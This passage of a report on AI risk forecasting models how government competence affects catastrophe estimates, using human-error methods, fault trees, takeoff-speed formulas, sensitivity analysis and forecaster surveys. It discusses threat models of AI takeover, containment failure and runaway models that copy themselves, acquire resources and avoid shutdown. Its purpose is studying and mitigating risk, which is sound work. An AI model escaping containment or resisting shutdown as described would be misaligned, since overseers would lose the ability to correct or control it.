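If there isn't enough time at all, the analyst sets the error rate to 100%. For poorly trained people under extreme stress with barely enough time, the formula gives an error rate of 500% for diagnosis, which is impossible. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavorable conditions. With $M$ for the product of the multipliers,

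$$p=\frac{p_0M}{p_0(M-1)+1}$$

This brings the 500% down to about 83%. Under the same conditions, the chance of error in an action is 13%, so by this method people in a badly prepared team are much more likely to misunderstand a crisis than to press the wrong button.

It would be a mistake to put these numbers into an AI forecast, because they describe trained crews in control rooms, and cabinet ministers have a different job. For those crews, "barely enough time" means about 20 minutes and "extra time" means about an hour. Even for nuclear plants, the numbers are less reliable than they look. Many come from a 1983 handbook and others from expert judgment. For poor training, the handbook entries that Boring and Blackman match to the multipliers of 10 and 3 show only a doubling of errors. Boring and Blackman also caution that the effects of the conditions may not multiply and that the conditions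 may not be independent. A short deadline, for instance, causes stress, so an analyst can easily count its effect twice.

SPAR-H is still useful as a list of questions. Its large multiplier for missing procedures is a reason to ask whether officials have a written plan for a runaway model before asking how clever they are. Staff at the American nuclear regulator have developed a newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

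### Where AI risk models put the human response

The illustrative model is an event tree, which starts with an incident and branches at each point where a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the catastrophe and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes power and then causes a catastrophe. All six of these conditions have to hold:

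- Superintelligence is possible through an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

In Barrett and Baum's model, government appears mainly as a possible source of review boards, which could stop risky projects or insist on containment. They note that one country's board may have no power over projects elsewhere and could miss secret ones. Containment in the model includes restrictions built into the AI, other AIs that keep it in check, and enhancements that help humans keep up with it. They say in a footnote that they do not model containment by the rest of society, so the diagram has no place for an agency that orders a cloud company to shut down its servers. A forecaster could add such an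 agency under "containment fails", but only for a slow takeoff, because Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one that leaves people no opportunity to intervene.

Their description of containment also switches from "or" to "and", which greatly changes the risk. They first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this as an AI taking off *and* escaping containment. If each defense independently has a 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 51% under the first version and 9% under the second. The second fits their scenario better, because if no AI takes off, there is no superintelligence to contain.

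Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. A forecaster who disagrees can leave out the conditions about what happens afterward, as with Carlsmith's last premise.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, maps the main arguments about AI risk as a network of connected questions. It covers the human response more fully by including the possibility that people fail to make advanced AI safe beforehand but correct its faults as they go. A fast takeoff makes that less likely. Developers and researchers could also make these corrections, so a forecaster would still have to estimate the government's share.

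More recent work adds detail but few numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces step-by-step routes to six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but does not calculate how likely they are. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) concludes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize. Forecasters who want to quantify government response will mostly have to model it themselves.

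### More than one government

When several governments are involved, the forecaster has to decide whether one success is enough to prevent the catastrophe or one failure is enough to cause it. If every copy of a runaway model is on servers that either of two governments could shut down, only one of them has to succeed. If both countries have copies and each government can shut down only those in its own country, both have to succeed. Both also have to succeed in a military crisis in which either side could start a war.

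For governments whose chances of success are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, the chance that the overall response fails is

$$\text{one success is enough: }\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)\qquad\qquad\text{one failure is enough: }1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

These formulas assume that the governments succeed or fail independently. If their competence is correlated, the forecaster should apply the formulas separately to each combination of competent and weak governments, then average the results. The table shows the results for two governments like the one in the example, each of which would fail 68% of the time on its own.

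| | Competence unrelated | Both competent or both weak |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 46% fail | 51% fail |
| One failure is enough | 90% fail | 85% fail |

A second government is less useful as a backup if it shares the first one's weaknesses. But when both have to succeed, it helps if their strengths coincide, because one strong government can't make up for a weak one. Allies that share intelligence, train together and buy the same AI tools are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so they belong nearer the right-hand column.

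The number of governments that have to act also matters. If copies of a model reach five countries and every government has to remove its own, five competent governments with a 0.576 chance each would all succeed only 6% of the time. Forecasters who expect a model to spread widely should be careful about giving much weight to any single government's competence.

### Response time against takeoff speed

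Whether a response works can depend on when it comes. In the anesthesia study, the patient gets worse while the anesthesiologist is still noticing, diagnosing and correcting the problem. The researchers followed both in steps of five seconds, with the chance of each change depending only on the current situation. A simple version of their approach gives a useful formula. Let $t_R$ be the average time officials need to stop the AI system and $t_A$ the average time before it is out of reach. If each process has the same chance of finishing in every hour that passes, then

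$$P(\text{officials finish first})=\frac{t_A}{t_A+t_R}$$

| Average time before the system is out of reach | Officials need 2 days on average | Officials need 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 83% | 91% |
| 1 day | 33% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 4% |

Working twice as fast helps officials most when they would otherwise take about as long to respond as the system takes to get out of reach. It raises their chance of acting in time by 17 percentage points when the system takes a day, but by only 2 when it takes an hour, because they are then almost certain to be too late even at double speed.

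An anesthesiologist can also slow a patient's decline to gain time for a proper diagnosis. Similarly, officials might cut off part of a system's computing power while they look for its other copies. This increases $t_A$ in the formula, which can help as much as deciding faster.

A constant chance per hour is a better assumption for healthy patients than for AI. A system that keeps improving itself would become harder to stop over time, so the formula probably overstates a slow government's chance of success. The forecaster also has to avoid counting time twice. In the illustrative model, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 are already the chances that officials finish each step in time. Someone who expects a faster takeoff should lower those numbers rather than keep them and multiply by the result of the race.

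### Counting political will only once

Political will causes the same problem, mostly at the step where officials decide. A forecaster who bases the 0.8 chance of an adequate decision on real crises has already included some lack of will, because leaders in those crises sometimes hesitated for political reasons. Suppose leaders would be willing to act 90% of the time. If the 0.8 covers both will and skill, willing leaders would decide adequately with a probability of 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89. Multiplying the 0.8 by 0.9 would count the lack of will twice and wrongly lower the government's chance of success from 0.576 to 0.518.

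The National Academies found a similar mistake in an oil spill study that assumed human error caused 80% of the risk and technical failure caused the rest. A mechanic's error could then count twice, once as a human error and again through the engine failure it caused.

*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) avoids part of this problem by modeling how people form an intention separately from how they carry it out. A forecaster can do the same by splitting "decide" into whether leaders would want to stop the system and whether officials could give them a workable plan in time. Other estimates in the model may also depend on assumptions about political will. For example, the forecaster may have set the 0.30 chance of an incident assuming that worried governments will regulate developers, and the 0.40 assuming that officials will press a reluctant company to act.

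Will and competence tend to rise and fall together, so using a single average for will would repeat the mistake of averaging each step first. The forecaster should use separate figures for will in the competent government and the weak one.

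## Testing how far the risk estimate moves

The illustrative model gives a 4.04% chance of catastrophe, but every number in it is a guess. Before spending weeks improving the guess about government competence, a forecaster should check how much a better guess could change the final estimate. Sensitivity to an input is how much the final estimate changes when that input changes and the rest stay fixed.

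### Changing one number at a time

The table gives the total risk after halving or doubling each of the model's main inputs.

| Input | Original value | Total risk if halved | Total risk if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident | 0.30 | 3.02% | 6.08% |
| Chance that the developer fails to contain it | 0.40 | 3.02% | 6.08% |
| Chance that it becomes a catastrophe if the government fails too | 0.25 | 3.02% | 6.08% |
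| Chance of catastrophe by the separate route | 0.02 | 3.04% | 6.04% |
| Chance that the government is competent | 0.40 | 4.29% | 3.53% |

The probability that the government is competent rather than weak affects the risk estimate least. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the total risk only from 4.04% to 4.29%. Even raising it from 0 to 1 would lower the total only from 4.55% to 3.27%.

Halving and doubling every input treats them all as equally uncertain, which is rarely true. Someone who has studied the government closely but has no idea how often an escaped AI would cause a catastrophe should try a narrow range for the government's competence and a very wide one for the catastrophe rate.

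The effect of competence is small for a reason that applies to any model of this kind. Let $q$ be the chance that the government is competent, $G$ the part of the risk that a perfect government response would remove, and $s_C$ and $s_W$ the chances that a competent and a weak government succeed. If $q$ changes by $\Delta q$, the total risk changes by

$$\Delta P(X)=-\,\Delta q\times G\times(s_C-s_W)$$

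In the example, $G$ is 3 percentage points and the two governments' chances of success differ by 0.426. Lowering $q$ by 0.2 therefore adds about 0.26 percentage points to the risk estimate. Competence matters a lot only if $G$ is large and competent governments do much better than weak ones.

### Changing the kind of crisis

Different assumptions about the crisis change the value of competence much more than they change the forecaster's opinion of the government.

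| Assumption | Risk if competent | Risk if weak | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27% | 4.55% | 1.28 |
| Takeoff is so fast that any government succeeds only 5% of the time | 4.85% | 4.85% | 0 |
| Uncontained incidents become catastrophes with probability 0.75 | 5.82% | 9.65% | 3.83 |
| The competent state also races, which doubles the chance of an incident | 4.54% | 4.55% | 0.01 |

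With a very fast takeoff, nothing a forecaster could learn about agencies would change the forecast. With more dangerous incidents, competence matters three times as much, because 9 rather than 3 percentage points of risk depend on the government's response. A forecaster who thinks most escaped AI systems would be deadly but slow has the most reason to study government.

If the competent state races to build powerful AI and doubles the chance of an incident, its advantage disappears, because the extra incidents cancel out its better handling of them. If racing raised the chance of an incident by half, the competent state's risk would be 3.91%, and it would keep about half its advantage.

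Each row changes one assumption, but in reality several would change together. A takeoff too fast for governments to handle would probably be too fast for many developers too, and would leave less time to limit the damage. Suppose it raised the developer's chance of failure to 0.6 and the chance that an uncontained incident becomes a catastrophe to 0.5. The risk would then be 10.55%, more than twice the 4.85% that the forecaster gets by changing only the government's chance of success.

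Testing such combinations is called joint variation. A forecaster can write a few scenarios by hand, or look at the spread of results from thousands of sets of inputs drawn by a computer. The draws must preserve the relationships between inputs. Otherwise many will describe impossible worlds, such as one where AI takes off overnight but officials have a week to respond.

A forecaster who is unsure about takeoff speed should average the results across the possible speeds. If the very fast takeoff in the table has a 50% chance of happening, a competent government would lower the risk by 0.64 percentage points instead of 1.28.

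The effect of competence is limited by how much of the risk depends on government action and by how much time governments have. In the original model, the risk is 2% if the government response is perfect and 5% if it is useless, so no discovery about government could move the forecast outside that range. Competence still matters, because the risk is 28% lower under a competent government than under a weak one, which would be an excellent result for most safety programs.

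### How much an answer is worth

The value of information is how far learning the answer to a question is expected to move a forecast. Unlike sensitivity, it takes into account how likely a change is.

If the forecaster learned for certain whether the government was competent, the risk estimate would have a 40% chance of falling by 0.77 percentage points and a 60% chance of rising by 0.51, an average movement of 0.61 points. Learning whether a serious incident was going to happen would move the estimate by 2.85 points on average, almost five times as far.

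Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use a different scale, on which moving from 1% to 2% counts for more than moving from 50% to 51%. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $c$ is a "yes" to the question,

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\text{not }c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the new probability $a$ is from the old one $b$. The researchers then divide by the highest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen. A score of 5% means the answer is expected to remove 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. In the worked model, learning whether the government is competent scores about 0.3%, compared with about 6.6% for learning whether there will be an incident.

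### What forecasters said would change their minds

The institute has twice asked people what evidence would change their forecasts of AI catastrophe. In the first study, Rosenberg and colleagues had 22 participants look for questions whose answers, available by 2030, would change their minds. The worried group's final forecast was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the best question they found would close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. The question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said a "yes" would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a "yes" had only about a 1% chance, so the question had little value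 for them.

That question is about AI, and another that mattered to the worried group was about war between major powers. Some evidence suggests that government mattered too. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them said one reason was that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That attention is evidence that governments are willing to act, but not that they would act competently. Karger also thought the two groups had deeper disagreements about how the world works, possibly including whether regulators usually respond well. If so, another report on a single agency is unlikely to bring the groups closer to agreement.

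McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for the second study, *Conditional Trees*. They asked each interviewee to name events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made careful forecasts on 13 of these questions and on ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Eleven experts each answered a few of the questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%.

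These are the tested questions that have something to do with government. The scores are percentages of the highest possible value of information.

| Event and deadline | Connection with government | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual (2050) | A panel judges the world's response | 6.34% | Not asked |
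| AI systems lock many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | The expert who suggested it also specified a poor response, but the final wording left that out | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| A developer tries to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (2050) | A regulator may have ordered the shutdown | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Governments put AI into nuclear weapons control, or nuclear experts worry about it (2030) | Governments' own use of AI | 0.68% | Not asked |
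| AI spending is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | How often members of Congress mention AI safety | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner (2030) | American and Chinese government spending, though private spending can also count | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Institutions decline (2050) | Corruption and autocracy, or falling donations by the rich | 0.26% | 0.25% |
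| The United States limits access to computing power (2050) | A new legal restriction | 0.13% | Not asked |

The question about an ineffectual response had the highest score of all 23, but that score depended heavily on one person with an extreme view, so it is weaker evidence that government matters than it looks. On average, the superforecasters gave the event a 6% chance and said it would make extinction 23 times as likely. No consistent forecaster could hold both views, because an event with a 6% chance can multiply a risk by at most about 17. The averages combine people who thought the event fairly likely but not very informative with someone who thought it unlikely but very informative.

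The score also combines the effects of a terrible disaster and a bad response to it. Learning that AI had killed a million people would alarm most forecasters however well governments reacted. To find out how much the response mattered, the researchers would have needed a second forecast for a world with the same deaths but an effective response.

The experts' 10.19% for political inattention has a similar problem, because the question also required experts to agree that alignment looked difficult. Corruption and autocracy, which are closer to what national indexes measure, scored near the bottom in both groups. That is consistent with such indexes having little value for AI forecasts, though corruption is only a rough guide to how an emergency agency would perform.

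The interviewees worried about bad responses more than the table suggests. One imagined an AI disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely, but the final question was only whether the United States and China would both join an international AI organization whose leaders understood existential risk. Another imagined repeated warning shots that politicians ignored, but the final question was only about how many warning shots there would be. A third imagined no progress on regulation, which became a question about private investment and public opinion. The researchers never finished writing a question about the world failing to regulate powerful AI by 2040.

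Other questions concerned treaties and export controls between the United States and China, mentions of AI safety in Congress, and a government AI program on the scale of Apollo. Forecasters spent at most a minute on each. Quick answers like these were a poor guide for events due by 2030, since they barely correlated with the careful answers the same people gave two months later.

### Newer forecasts

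The clearest evidence that policy can move a forecast comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert in the study put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that experts lowered their forecasts almost to the original level when they assumed a set of precautions, including safeguards on AI models and a legal requirement that companies making custom DNA screen their orders.

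If the precautions brought the risk back to 0.3%, they would remove four fifths of it, a much bigger effect than competence has in the worked model. But a forecast that assumes screening is in place doesn't account for whether inspectors could enforce it, and doubt about that is a reason to expect a smaller drop. Ord's and Shah's paired forecasts have a similar gap, since they compare different amounts of effort.

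The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how forecasters responded to a 2025 randomized trial by Active Site, which measured how much access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved noticeably closer together, although they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results. They expected the risk to be twice as high if a future trial found that AI improved performance fivefold.

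Nobody has run an equivalent trial of government competence, but researchers could time several agencies as they try to trace the same simulated escape, and ask forecasters for their risk estimates before and after the exercise.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. In May and June 2026, the panel judged that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Many of these forecasts were conditional on how fast AI progresses rather than on how well governments respond. Over the previous nine months, the panel had also raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Conditional forecasts from 2023 may therefore start from a view of AI that the people who made them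 no longer hold.

McCaslin and colleagues posted four of their highest-scoring questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, including the one about an ineffectual response. The Manifold version of that question is more useful for studying government because it asks whether the policy response would be insufficient *if* AI killed more than a million people. Forecasters therefore have to judge only the response, not the chance of the disaster. It may still be decades before anyone can settle the question.

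### Small samples and mixed-up causes

These studies are useful for deciding what to ask, but their numbers are poor inputs for a model. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores of any two questions in the main survey, so the order of the questions in the table could easily change with another eight people.

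The probabilities are also tiny, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up the next year, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have changed their minds because of news or because they had thought through scenarios. Either way, the changes were larger than those most of the questions would have caused.

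The second study also covered only extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Competence could matter more for a catastrophe that kills ten million people, because a health department or a cybersecurity agency could do more about it.

Conditional forecasts also mix cause with correlation, which is an even harder problem. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask participants to consider only causes. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction was *less* likely if nobody had built a well-aligned AGI by 2070. A world without well-aligned AGI may just be a world without any AGI, so this forecast probably doesn't mean they thought aligned AI was dangerous.

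Forecasts that depend on government competence can produce the same confusion, because governments may prepare better when the danger is greater. Suppose a dangerous world and a safer one are equally likely. In the dangerous world, the risk is 10% with a weak response and 6% with a competent one. In the safer world, it is 1% and 0.6%. If fear makes governments competent in 70% of dangerous worlds but only 20% of safer ones, the correct conditional forecasts are 4.8% for a competent government and 3.5% for a weak one. Someone who read these forecasts as cause and effect would conclude that competence raises the risk, when it actually cuts the risk by 40% in both worlds.

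Something similar may explain an odd result about warning shots. The experts thought that extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI systems locked large numbers of people out of their money or their vote. A reader asked why such a shock wouldn't make people safer by provoking a response. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that this harm might not provoke much of a response. In the earlier study, the worried group expected a series of increasingly deadly or costly AI disasters to lower the risk, mostly because people would react. A warning shot is both evidence of danger and a reason to act, and forecasters can disagree about which effect is larger.

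A forecaster can separate the two effects by fixing the level of danger and then comparing a competent response with a weak one. They can also imagine changing only the government, for instance by giving an agency a trained shutdown team the day before the incident.

### Writing questions that resolve within a year

Most of the questions in the second study won't have answers until 2030 or later, which is too late to help anyone worried about 2028. A forecaster can get answers sooner by choosing tasks that officials will have to do anyway or could easily rehearse.

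A good question specifies an agency, a task, a deadline and the public evidence that will settle it. It should be about finished work, because a new law or a bigger budget mostly shows political will. The event also shouldn't be too unlikely. McCaslin and colleagues wanted events with at least a 10% chance, but found that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable ones. Their own questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites, so popularity is not a good guide to which questions to use.

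A forecaster could start with these three questions about the United States:

- If somebody first reports publicly between January 1 and September 30, 2027, that an AI model has broken into an outside organization's computers without permission, will a federal agency publish its own finding about the cause within 30 days? (Use the first such report, and cancel the question if there is none.)
- By November 30, 2027, will CISA publish a final national plan for cyber incidents that names the official who decides whether to seek the shutdown of a runaway AI system?
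- By November 30, 2027, will a federal agency publish the results of a drill in which a cloud company disconnected a test system within six hours of the agency's request?

The first question is about interpreting evidence, the second about deciding and the third about acting. The answers to all three can mislead, so they should move the forecast only partway. An agency might identify the cause of a break-in and keep it secret, the White House might delay a good plan for political reasons, and a company that cooperates in a drill might refuse in a real emergency.

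To work out how far the risk estimate would move, the forecaster estimates the chance of a "yes" from a competent government and from a weak one. The expected movement is the difference between those two chances multiplied by 0.61 percentage points, which is how far the estimate would move if the forecaster knew for certain whether the government was competent.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if competent | Chance of "yes" if weak | Expected movement in percentage points |
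|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause within 30 days | 60% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Naming who decides | 50% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Disconnecting a test system | 30% | 5% | 0.15 |

These chances are also illustrative, and a forecaster should write down real ones before the answers are known. With the chances in the table, a "yes" to the first question would lower the estimate of catastrophe from 4.04% to 3.70%, and a "no" would raise it to 4.23%.
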